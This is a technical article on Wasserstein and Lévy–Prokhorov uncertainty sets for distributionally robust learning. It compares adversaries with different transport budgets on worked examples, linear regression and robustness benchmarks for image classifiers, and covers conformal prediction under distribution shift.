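For finite $p$, only an inequality holds. Staib and Jegelka prove that for every $p$ the worst expected loss over a $W_p$ ball of radius ε is at least the adversarial risk. If no input moves farther than ε, then the $p$-th-power average of the moves is also at most ε, so the ball allows everything the pointwise adversary can do. But the ball limits only the average, so it also allows some inputs to move farther than ε if others move less.

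With the same three inputs and the loss $x^2$, a $W_2$ ball of radius 0.5 allows any set of moves whose mean square is at most 0.25. The pointwise attack uses a third of this allowance on the input 0, where it raises the loss by only 0.25. The best attack under $W_2$ moves each input in proportion to its size, so 0 stays where it is, 1 moves to about 1.39 and 2 moves to about 2.77. This raises the average loss to 3.21, compared with 2.92 for the pointwise attack.

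## How does the Wasserstein-infinity ball differ from Wasserstein-1 and Wasserstein-2 balls?

At equal radius, the $W_\infty$ ball is the smallest of the Wasserstein balls. Since $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, a distribution within ε of the data under $W_\infty$ is also within ε under $W_2$, and one within ε under $W_2$ is also within ε under $W_1$:

$$\{Q:W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\}\subseteq\{Q:W_2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\}\subseteq\{Q:W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

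An adversary with a larger set to choose from can do at least as much damage, so for any classifier and loss, the worst expected loss is lowest over the $W_\infty$ ball and highest over the $W_1$ ball.

The worst expected loss can be infinite under $W_1$ even when it is finite under $W_\infty$ and $W_2$. In the earlier example with inputs 0, 1 and 2, loss $x^2$ and ε = 0.5, it was 2.92 under $W_\infty$ and 3.21 under $W_2$. Under $W_1$, the adversary can move a small share $m$ of the mass a distance ε/m, which keeps the average distance at ε. The loss at the destination is about $(\varepsilon/m)^2$, so the move adds about $\varepsilon^2/m$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $m$ shrinks. Under $W_2$, the same share can move only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m}$, so the added loss stays near $\varepsilon^2$.

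### A price on distance

A finite-$p$ adversary has one budget for the whole data distribution. All inputs draw on it, and so do all classes, so the problem no longer splits by label as it did for $W_\infty$. The standard way to untangle a shared budget is to put a price on it. Write $z$ for an input with its label, $\varphi(z)$ for its loss, and let $d$ be infinite between points with different labels. Then

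$$\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\varphi(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The adversary may now move each input anywhere, but incurs a penalty of λ times the $p$-th power of the distance. A low λ makes the second term large because long moves incur little penalty, while a high λ keeps most inputs near their original positions but makes the first term large. At the best λ, the adversary would choose moves that use exactly its budget.

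It is easy to check that the right-hand side of this formula is an upper bound for every λ. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a coupling whose average $p$-th-power distance is at most $\varepsilon^p$. The expected loss under $Q$, minus λ times that average, cannot exceed the second term, because the second term moves each input to maximize the loss minus λ times the $p$-th power of the distance moved. Adding back at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ gives the bound. It is harder to prove that some λ makes the two sides equal. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) takes this from a general theorem by Luhao Zhang, Jincheng Yang and Rui Gao. For a training set, the version it states requires little more than a measurable loss.

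For the three inputs under $W_2$, the optimal dual multiplier is about 3.58. With this multiplier, the moves that maximize loss minus the transport penalty are those of the best $W_2$ attack described earlier.

To see what happens as $p$ grows, measure the price in different units by writing $\lambda=\mu/\varepsilon^p$. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mu+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\Big\{\varphi(z')-\mu\Big(\frac{d(z,z')}{\varepsilon}\Big)^p\Big\}\Big].$$

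For any positive μ, the penalty is a multiple of Kim and Kwon's smooth cost, and as $p$ grows it becomes a hard limit of ε on how far the adversary can move each input. The value of μ then no longer affects the adversary's choices, so minimizing over μ sends the leading term to zero. At least for a bounded loss, this leaves the adversarial risk, in which the adversary solves a separate problem for each input.

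### Where a shared budget goes

Under the zero-one loss the finite-$p$ adversary has an especially simple best plan. A correctly classified input is worth moving only to the nearest point where the classifier is wrong, since a longer trip costs more and the loss can't go above 1. Let $r_i$ be the distance from input $i$ to that point, with $r_i=0$ if the classifier already gets the input wrong. With $n$ equally weighted inputs, the adversary only has to decide how much mass $v_i$ to push into error from each one:

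$$\max_v\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i^p\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,\qquad 0\le v_i\le\tfrac1n.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) point out in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that this is a fractional knapsack problem. In a knapsack problem, one chooses which items to pack under a weight limit, and in the fractional version one may pack part of an item. Here all items are worth the same, so the adversary takes the lightest first, starting with the inputs nearest to misclassification and working outwards until the budget runs out.

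Suppose a classifier labels five points correctly, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the error region, and the ball has radius ε = 0.3. Each point carries a fifth of the mass, so moving a point at distance $r$ into the error region uses $0.2\,r^p$ of the $\varepsilon^p$ that a Wasserstein-$p$ ball allows.

| Distance to error | Cost under $W_1$ | Moved under $W_1$ | Cost under $W_2$ | Moved under $W_2$ | Moved under $W_\infty$ |
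|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | all | 0.002 | all | all |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | all | 0.008 | all | all |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | all | 0.05 | all | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | 70% | 0.20 | 15% | none |
| 2 | 0.40 | none | 0.80 | none | none |
| Budget | 0.30 | | 0.09 | | |
| Worst error | | 74% | | 63% | 40% |

The $W_\infty$ adversary can flip only the first two points. It needs 0.1 of the 0.3 it may use on the first point, and it cannot use the rest elsewhere. The $W_1$ and $W_2$ adversaries can use the rest on points farther out. This helps less as $p$ grows, and the worst error falls from 52% for $p=4$ to 41% for $p=10$.

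Both finite-$p$ adversaries split the fourth point. An attacker who had to send each point to a single destination would get only 60% in both cases, so randomising can help against a fixed classifier, unlike under $W_\infty$. Randomising makes little difference on a real test set, because the greedy plan never needs to split more than one input.

A more consequential difference is that, for finite $p$, the worst-case error at one input depends on the other inputs. Suppose the two nearest points were instead at distance 2. The $W_1$ adversary would then use 0.1 of its transport budget on the point at 0.5 and the remaining 0.2 on the point at 1. The share of the latter point's mass that is misclassified in the worst case would rise from 70% to 100%, even though neither the point nor the boundary has moved. A single image can therefore be called robust at radius ε under $W_\infty$, whereas for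 finite $p$ the statement makes sense only for a whole dataset.

At very small radii, the $W_\infty$ adversary cannot cause any error on the five points until ε reaches 0.1, but the $W_1$ adversary can move a small part of the nearest point's mass across the decision boundary at any positive radius, and at ε = 0.01 it already causes 10% error. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this difference to show that the two objectives favour different classifiers. On a finite training set and for small enough ε, a classifier minimises the worst error over the $W_1$ ball exactly when it has the largest margin among those with the fewest training errors, where the margin is the shortest distance a correctly classified point must move to be misclassified. Under the pointwise $W_\infty$ objective, if the data are separable and ε is below the largest possible margin, every classifier with a margin above ε has zero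 adversarial error, so a larger margin brings no further improvement.

The "small enough" condition is severe. For $n$ equally weighted, separable examples, their threshold is the largest margin divided by $n$, which is tiny for 50,000 training images. Above that threshold, the $W_1$ objective depends on the average distance to error of the data closest to error. In the example, the nearest 74% of the mass has an average distance of about 0.405, and 0.74 × 0.405 is about 0.3, the budget. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that this relation holds in general, so minimising the worst error means maximising that average. Financial mathematicians call this average the conditional value-at-risk.

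### When the choice of p makes no difference

A shared budget helps the adversary only if some inputs repay it better than others. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, make this precise for small radii. If the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how steeply it can change, then for $p>1$

$$\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]=\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]+\varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla\varphi\|_*^{\,q}\big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

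The gradient is with respect to the input, and its dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of change in the input. For $p=\infty$, $q$ is 1 and the formula contains the average of these rates. For $p=2$, it contains their root mean square, which is larger unless all the rates are equal. As $p$ falls towards 1, the formula depends increasingly on the inputs with the highest rates.

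The same result gives a near-optimal attack, which moves each input in the direction that increases the loss fastest, by a distance proportional to $\|\nabla\varphi\|_*^{\,q-1}$. For $p=\infty$, the exponent is zero and every input moves by ε. For $p=2$, an input where the loss is twice as steep moves twice as far.

The three inputs with loss $x^2$ show how good the approximation is. This loss is not Lipschitz on the whole line, but the formula still works here. The slopes are 0, 2 and 4, with an average of 2 and a root mean square of 2.58. The estimates are 2.67 for $W_\infty$ and 2.96 for $W_2$, each exactly 0.25 below the true value because the first-order formula omits the $\varepsilon^2$ term.

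If the slope is the same everywhere, all the averages coincide. For an affine loss $\varphi(x)=a\cdot x+b$ the agreement is exact at every radius and includes $p=1$. Moving an input by a distance $t$ raises the loss by at most $\|a\|_*t$, so an average move of ε raises the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon\|a\|_*$. That caps the damage over the $W_1$ ball. Shifting all the data by ε in the steepest direction achieves the cap, and the shifted distribution lies in the $W_\infty$ ball. Since all the other balls lie between these two, every $p$ gives

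$$\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]+\varepsilon\|a\|_*.$$

This requires the loss to be affine as well as the model. For example, a linear classifier on the five points above can be scored by their average signed distance to its boundary, with misclassified points counted as negative. The average is 0.76, and an adversary with radius 0.3 can lower it to 0.46 under any $p$. The error rate is not affine, and its worst case ranges from 40% to 74% depending on $p$.

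### Linear regression

Squared error is the next simplest case, and here the whole family from $p=2$ to $p=\infty$ has a compact description. Stefansson and colleagues study linear regression in which the adversary can change the inputs $x_i$ but not the targets $y_i$. With coefficients β, they prove that the worst expected squared error is

$$\sup_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|x_i^\top\beta-y_i|+t_i\|\beta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge0,\ \ \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

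Each $t_i$ is the distance that the adversary moves example $i$. At $p=\infty$ every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$, and the result is adversarial training for linear regression. At $p=2$ the adversary moves examples with larger errors farther, and the supremum is $(\mathrm{RMSE}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. If $d$ is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, minimising this is the square-root Lasso, a version of the Lasso whose penalty one can set without knowing how noisy the data are. Below $p=2$ the worst case is infinite, for the reason given at the start with $x^2$.

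In this setting, Stefansson and colleagues derive error bounds that shrink at the same rates for every $p$ from 2 to ∞, even though the adversaries differ. They bound the average squared difference between the fitted values and the true, noise-free ones. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ if ε shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the true coefficients are sparse and the inputs are not too strongly correlated, it falls like $1/n$. In both cases, ε can be chosen without knowing the noise level. Simulations with $p$ = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ followed the predicted rates. However, these are upper bounds, and the simulated problems had two or ten coefficients, so there may well be settings in which $p$ matters more.

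They do find one difference when there are more coefficients than examples, so that many choices of β fit the data exactly. For a small enough radius, the best β for every $p$ is the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. As the radius grows, the $W_2$ solution usually keeps fitting the data exactly up to a larger radius than the others do. The $W_2$ adversary is the strongest of the family, but it raises the worst loss above the others' only for fits with uneven errors. An exact fit has the same worst loss, $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, for every $p\ge2$, which makes it relatively more attractive under $W_2$.

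### Neural networks under the three adversaries

Nobody can compute the distances $r_i$ exactly for neural networks, so the evidence comes from attacks. Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Bai and colleagues built what they believe to be the first attacks designed for finite $p$. They extended projected gradient descent, the usual pointwise attack, which repeatedly changes an input to raise the loss and projects it back within the budget. Their version scales the steps as in the formula above and projects the whole dataset back into the Wasserstein ball. They tested it on leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that have done well against pointwise attacks. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), the networks' average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, a standard set of pointwise attacks,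 and 45.46% under the best $W_2$ attack from Bai and colleagues.

The strength of the $W_2$ attack depended heavily on its loss. It left an accuracy of 61.32% with cross-entropy and 79.00% with another common attack loss, both higher than the 57.66% under the pointwise attack. Since the $W_\infty$ ball lies inside the $W_2$ ball, the worst-case accuracy over the $W_2$ ball is at most 57.66%, so these two attacks must have missed much worse distributions. Bai and colleagues explain that an ordinary loss wastes budget by rewarding the attack for pushing inputs that the network already gets wrong. The loss in their best attack is zero for such inputs.

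They also used the first-order formula to estimate robust accuracy in about a fiftieth of the time their attacks take. The estimates are reliable only at small radii. At a radius of 8/255, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than their measured accuracy under a pointwise attack.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, apply the knapsack idea more directly. Their attack first collects candidate destinations for each image. One of their search methods starts from a correctly classified image, picks the few wrong labels with the highest scores, and steps towards each until the network's prediction changes. It then repeatedly halves the last step to land just past the boundary. After the search, a linear programme divides each image's mass among its candidates to cause the most errors within the shared budget. The programme counts errors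 directly instead of using a training loss, which can rank classifiers differently.

They tested 18 RobustBench networks: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and four for ImageNet. They used all 10,000 test images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet, with the $\ell_\infty$ norm throughout. The fullest comparison covers one ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for each dataset. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

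| ResNet-18 trained on | Radius | Clean accuracy | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

More robust networks also lose a lot of accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network, a large Wide ResNet, had 93.68% clean accuracy, 73.82% under $W_\infty$, 42.57% under $W_2$ and 28.53% under $W_1$.

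The $W_\infty$ figures are probably close to the truth, because researchers have refined pointwise attacks for years and the strongest ones agree fairly well. The finite-$p$ figures are less certain. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the $W_2$ attack of Bai and colleagues reduced accuracy to 46.71%. When Le and colleagues used that attack only to find candidates and then optimised the division of mass, accuracy fell to 31.42%, and their own search lowered it to 25.19%. The earlier average of 45.46% was therefore very likely too optimistic, and the newer figures may be as well. If the $W_\infty$ figures are nearly exact, better finite-$p$ attacks can only widen the gap.

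The detailed results fit the theory. Halving the last step, to stop just past the boundary, lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points under $W_1$ and $W_2$. It made almost no difference for most attacks under $W_\infty$, where an adversary gains nothing by saving distance. Similarly, optimising the division of mass changed the $W_\infty$ results for the three ResNet-18s by at most 0.06 points.

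In the CIFAR-10 case, the low $W_1$ figure comes mainly from small changes to many images, rather than from altering some beyond recognition. The adversary turned 71.7% of the images from right to wrong while moving the whole dataset by at most 8/255 on average, so the images it flipped moved by at most about 11/255 on average. It did not need to move the 15.4% of images that the network already got wrong, and it could flip those near the decision boundary by moving them only a little. Many of the remaining images must have had a misclassified point only slightly beyond the 8/255 cap.

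The ranking of networks can also depend on which Wasserstein distance is used. A Wide ResNet that Yuancheng Xu and co-workers published in 2023 kept 65.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $W_\infty$, behind at least five of the other networks. It ranked second under both $W_2$, where it kept 40.76%, and $W_1$. A network's accuracy at a single cap measures how many images have an error within that distance, but it doesn't measure how far away the errors are for the rest.

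### A cap on each input or an average over all of them

A cap on each input suits an attacker whose every input has to pass inspection. If a reviewer can see that a photograph uploaded to a content filter has been doctored, it doesn't help the attacker to have left a thousand others unchanged. An average budget would allow a larger change to that photograph because the others were unchanged. An average budget also assumes a well-informed attacker, because dividing it well requires knowing how close the other inputs are to an error. Bai and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of both the network and the data distribution.

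Limiting the average distance makes more sense than capping each distance if the concern is that the data distribution is somewhat wrong. *Deep hedging* uses neural networks to choose trades that offset a financial risk, and each training example is a path of prices over time. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) uses a $W_p$ ball, in which all the paths share a common budget for how far they move. A model of prices may describe most paths well and a few very badly. A cap on each path's distance would have to be large enough for the worst paths, and would then allow equally large errors in all the others.

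Finite-$p$ balls contain some distributions that are unrealistic as attacks on images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two images are more than 1 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. At a radius of 8/255, the $W_1$ adversary can therefore replace 3.1% of the images with any others, as long as it keeps the labels. A classifier that errs only on one bizarre image per class, far from the data, still has a robust accuracy of at most 96.9% under $W_1$. The $W_2$ adversary can replace only 0.1% of the images in this way, and the $W_\infty$ adversary can replace none.

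For the same reason, the three adversaries are not equally strong at the same radius. To cause 40% error on the five points, the $W_\infty$ adversary needs a radius of 0.2, the $W_2$ adversary 0.1 and the $W_1$ adversary 0.06. Bai and colleagues recommend smaller radii for $W_2$, which can make the comparison fairer, but no fixed conversion between radii exists because it depends on the classifier and the data. If all five points were 0.2 from the error region, a $W_1$ radius of 0.06 would cause 30% error, while a $W_\infty$ radius of 0.2 would cause 100%.

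## How does it compare with sets that reweight data or allow outliers?

Every Wasserstein ball measures a change in the data by how far probability mass moves. Another large family of uncertainty sets limits how much the probabilities can change, regardless of distance.

### Changing the weights

To define an f-divergence, choose a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. If $Q$ has mass only where $P$ has mass, let $w(z)$ be the factor by which $Q$ scales the probability at $z$. Then

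$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[f(w(z))\big].$$

The factors average to 1 under $P$, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=P$. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ gives the total variation (TV) distance. The uncertainty set is the ball of radius $r$ around $P$, which contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most $r$.

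*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) sets the divergence to infinity if $Q$ has mass where $P$ has none. This is correct for KL, but the TV distance is defined for any two distributions and never exceeds 1, so a TV ball around $P$ can contain distributions with mass where $P$ has none.

Take again the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 10. The table gives the size of four changes to it.

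| Change | KL | TV | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights become 51% and 49% | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 10 |
| The weights become 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Both points move by 0.001 | ∞ | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% of the mass moves from 0 to −1000 | ∞ | 0.01 | 1000 |

A KL ball of radius 1 around this distribution contains exactly the distributions that divide the mass between 0 and 10. In a $W_\infty$ ball of radius 1, the mass can move by up to 1, so half of it stays within 1 of 0 and the other half within 1 of 10.

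Reweighting describes a change in how often each kind of example appears in the data. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of patients in one group and 20% in another. At a hospital where the first group makes up 80% of patients and the second makes up the rest, its overall error is 5.6%. At a second hospital, where the groups are equally large, its error is 11%, although no individual scan looks any different. The second hospital's distribution has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the first's. If scans from the two groups are more than ε apart, the second distribution is outside the $W_\infty$ ball of radius ε around the first.

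A KL ball around the training set excludes attacks that change the inputs. A sticker on a stop sign produces an image that was not in the data, so the KL divergence is infinite however small the sticker is. A classifier with no training errors therefore has a worst-case error of zero over a KL ball of any radius, even if every training example sits just beside the decision boundary. For adversarial robustness, Birrell and Shen therefore rule out sets that only reweight the data.

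### Small moves for all the data, large ones for a few

In a $W_\infty$ ball, no mass may move farther than ε. The Lévy–Prokhorov (LP) ball has a second parameter, ρ, and lets up to that fraction of the mass move farther:

$$\inf_{\gamma}\ \gamma\big(d(X,X')>\varepsilon\big)\le\rho.$$

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that $Q$ satisfies this condition exactly when two steps can turn $P$ into $Q$. The first step moves each unit of mass by at most ε, which gives some $\tilde P$ in the $W_\infty$ ball. The second replaces a fraction ρ of $\tilde P$ with anything, which gives a $Q$ within TV distance ρ of $\tilde P$.

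To prove this, take a coupling $(X,X')$ that attains the infimum, and let $\tilde X=X'$ when $X'$ is within ε of $X$ and $\tilde X=X$ otherwise. Then $\tilde X$ is always within ε of $X$ and differs from $X'$ with probability at most ρ. Conversely, if $\tilde X$ has these two properties, then $X'$ can be more than ε from $X$ only when $X'\neq\tilde X$, which happens with probability at most ρ.

The set reduces to the $W_\infty$ ball when ρ = 0, which rules out the second step, and to the TV ball when ε = 0, which rules out the first. A $W_\infty$ ball is a poor fit for the clerk who misplaces the decimal point in one record in a thousand, but here ρ = 0.001 covers the error no matter how wrong the record is.

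For the zero-one loss, the worst error is easy to compute. If $A$ is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the first step can bring the error up to $P(A^\varepsilon)$, and the second can add at most ρ:

$$\sup_{Q}\,Q(A)=\min\{1,\ P(A^\varepsilon)+\rho\}.$$

The five equally weighted points from the previous section, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the error region, give these worst-case errors:

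| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| ε = 0.1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| ε = 0.3 | 40% | 50% | 60% |

The top row is the TV ball and the left column is the $W_\infty$ ball. The second step ignores distance, so the extra 10% can come from the point at distance 2 as easily as from the point at 0.5. Under a $W_1$ constraint, moving the same mass over the longer distance would use more of the adversary's budget.

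An older model of outliers, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s, mixes the true distribution with an arbitrary one in proportions 1 − ρ and ρ. The outliers then replace an equal share of the points that are already misclassified and those that are not. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the worst error would be 46% instead of 50%.

When the loss has no upper limit, letting a fraction ρ of the mass move any distance can make the worst expected loss infinite. This happens for any positive ρ with the loss $x^2$ and the inputs 0, 1 and 2, whereas a $W_2$ ball of radius 0.5 gives a worst expected loss of 3.21. If inputs have to lie between −3 and 3, the worst expected loss for ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 is finite, at 3.79. The adversary moves each input by 0.5 and then moves a tenth of the total mass from the input with the lowest loss to 3.

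### Prediction sets that survive a shift

Aolaritei and colleagues use the LP ball for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. The method scores each pair of input and label, with higher scores for labels that fit the model's prediction worse. One such score is the negative logarithm of the label's predicted probability. To include the right label 90% of the time, the method sets a threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of the scores on held-out calibration data. The prediction set for a new input contains every label that scores at or below this threshold. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that the new data follow the same distribution as the calibration data.

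To allow for a shift, they first carry the LP ball over from the data to the scores. If the score changes by at most $k$ times the distance that an input moves, a ball with parameters ε and ρ around the data becomes, at worst, a ball with parameters $k\varepsilon$ and ρ around the scores. Scores are single numbers, so the worst case has a simple form. Writing ε for the parameter on the score scale, the threshold for coverage β rises to

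$$\text{quantile}_{\beta+\rho}(P)+\varepsilon.$$

The two parameters, ε and ρ, act separately. Small moves can raise every score by ε, so the threshold has to rise by ε. Outliers can push a fraction ρ of the scores above any threshold, so the threshold must also cover an extra fraction ρ of the original scores.

Suppose the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the robust threshold is the 92nd percentile plus ε, which is 0.92 + 0.05 = 0.97. If the threshold stayed at 0.9, coverage could fall to 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83, or 83%. If ρ exceeds 10% and scores have no upper limit, no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage. For a pure $W_\infty$ shift, the robust threshold is the 90th percentile plus ε. A finite calibration set of n scores needs a further correction of order 1/n.

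Aolaritei and colleagues tested the LP method on MNIST, ImageNet and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. For the first two, they added random noise to every pixel of the test images and changed between 1% and 5% of the test labels. Ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% coverage target as the shift grew, while the LP method stayed at or above it. An older method based on the χ² divergence, another f-divergence, also met the target, but its radius had to be tuned for each shift. The two robust methods gave sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the LP sets were much smaller on MNIST. The researchers used $k=2$ because the theoretical value of $k$ gave very loose bounds, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover these runs.

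The iWildCam shift is natural, since the test photographs come from cameras in new positions, with different light, backgrounds and mixtures of animals. Over a grid of values for ε and ρ, the smallest prediction sets that reached 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. Finding those values required labelled photographs from the new cameras, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave choosing ε and ρ automatically to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) has since applied the same two corrections to safe planning.

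### A guarantee for shifts in the score

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, aim for a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal coverage, which holds on average over possible calibration sets but may fail for a particular one. In their test on unshifted ImageNet images, only 55% of random calibration sets reached 90% coverage. They therefore require at least 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets, and achieve it by raising the percentile slightly to allow for sampling error.

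They show that this guarantee still holds under a $W_\infty$ shift if one adds ε to the threshold, where ε bounds the $W_\infty$ distance between the distributions of the calibration scores and the new scores. Some coupling pairs each new score with a calibration score within ε of it, so whenever the calibration score is at most $t$, the new one is at most $t+\varepsilon$. For an LP shift, they also raise the percentile by ρ.

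They calibrated on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested on the other 49,000 after corrupting them with noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur, across 200 random calibration sets. An uninformative prediction set contains all 1,000 labels.

| Correction | ε | ρ | Average coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Median labels per set | Trials with uninformative sets |
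|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| $W_\infty$, stronger guarantee | 0.008 | – | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| LP, average guarantee | 0.002 | 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| LP, stronger guarantee | 0.002 | 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |

The score here is 1 minus the predicted probability, which cannot exceed 1. If adding ε raises the threshold above 1, the prediction set includes every label. Long and colleagues conclude that, on such a score, gaining robustness through ρ enlarges the sets less than gaining it through ε, and say that this explains the larger sets of the $W_\infty$ methods. Their figures support only part of that. The $W_\infty$ correction sometimes returned every label, but its median set was smaller than that of the LP correction with the same guarantee. The LP parameters also had an advantage, because they were chosen so that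 the average guarantee gave 90% coverage at this severity. At higher severity, all the methods with fixed parameters lost coverage.

In a second experiment, Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later by assuming constant speed and direction, and used the error in metres as the score. They calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on vehicles that were turning. The 90th percentile of the error was 29.7 metres for the turning vehicles, compared with 20.2 metres for those driving straight.

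| Correction | ε | ρ | Average coverage | Radius of the predicted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| $W_\infty$, stronger guarantee | 8 m | – | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| LP, stronger guarantee | 5 m | 0.05 | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

The $W_\infty$ correction reached the target with the smaller region, but its guarantee did not apply because the shift was larger than the assumed 8 metres. In one dimension, $W_\infty$ is the largest gap between matching percentiles, so the two distributions of errors are at least 9.5 metres apart. Coverage still reached the target because the allowance for sampling error had added nearly 3 metres. None of these methods can estimate the size of the shift.

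### Reweighting and moving together

The LP ball gives its adversary separate allowances for small moves and for outliers. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, give theirs one budget to spend on reweighting and movement. The adversary first reweights $P$ to get an intermediate distribution $M$, then transports $M$ to $Q$, and the total cost is

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_M\big\{D(M\,\|\,P)+C(M,Q)\big\},$$

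where $D$ is a divergence such as KL and $C$ is the lowest average transport cost. The uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with a total cost of at most $r$. Such a set can include both new inputs and new group proportions.

With KL, the worst expected loss has a convenient dual form:

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi_\lambda(z)/\lambda}\big]\Big\},\qquad \varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\varphi(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\big\}.$$

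The supremum is the same kind of penalized attack that appeared for finite-$p$ balls. The exponential reweights the examples, and at the optimal λ each example's weight is proportional to $e^{\varphi_\lambda(z)/\lambda}$. If moves up to ε carry no penalty and longer ones are forbidden, $\varphi_\lambda(z)$ is the worst loss within ε of $z$, and only reweighting uses the budget. At $r=0$, only the adversarial risk remains.

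For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with loss $x^2$, the worst expected losses are as follows.

| | No movement | Moves of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.67 | 2.92 |
| Reweighting with a KL budget of 0.05 | 2.21 | 3.72 |

In the last case, the adversary gives the moved inputs weights of 23%, 29% and 48%. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because moving the inputs widens the differences between their losses, which makes reweighting more effective.

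Training gives the extra weight to the examples in each batch that are most vulnerable to attack. Birrell and Ebrahimi added this reweighting to three existing variants of adversarial training. They report improvements against AutoAttack of 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100, with little extra computation. AutoAttack perturbs each example separately, so these gains aren't evidence that the method protects against changes in group proportions, which the wider set was also meant to cover.

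For these sets, Birrell and Shen bound the gap between the lowest worst-case loss that any model can achieve on $n$ examples and the corresponding value for the true distribution. With high probability, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ for common choices of divergence and cost. Unlike some earlier bounds, this one does not grow as the budget $r$ shrinks. The theorem for combined sets applies only to classification with a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate. It also requires enough examples of every class, because an adversary can't give more weight to a class that is missing from the sample.

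That theorem requires a finite transport cost for every move within a class, so it doesn't cover a hard cap on distance. It does cover a soft cap, where moves up to a limit have zero cost and longer moves have increasing cost. The guarantee for transport without reweighting includes the hard cap. In the worked example for that case, the bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by $n$, so it is probably far too loose for a network with more parameters than training examples.

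### Is a hard cap too narrow for natural shifts?

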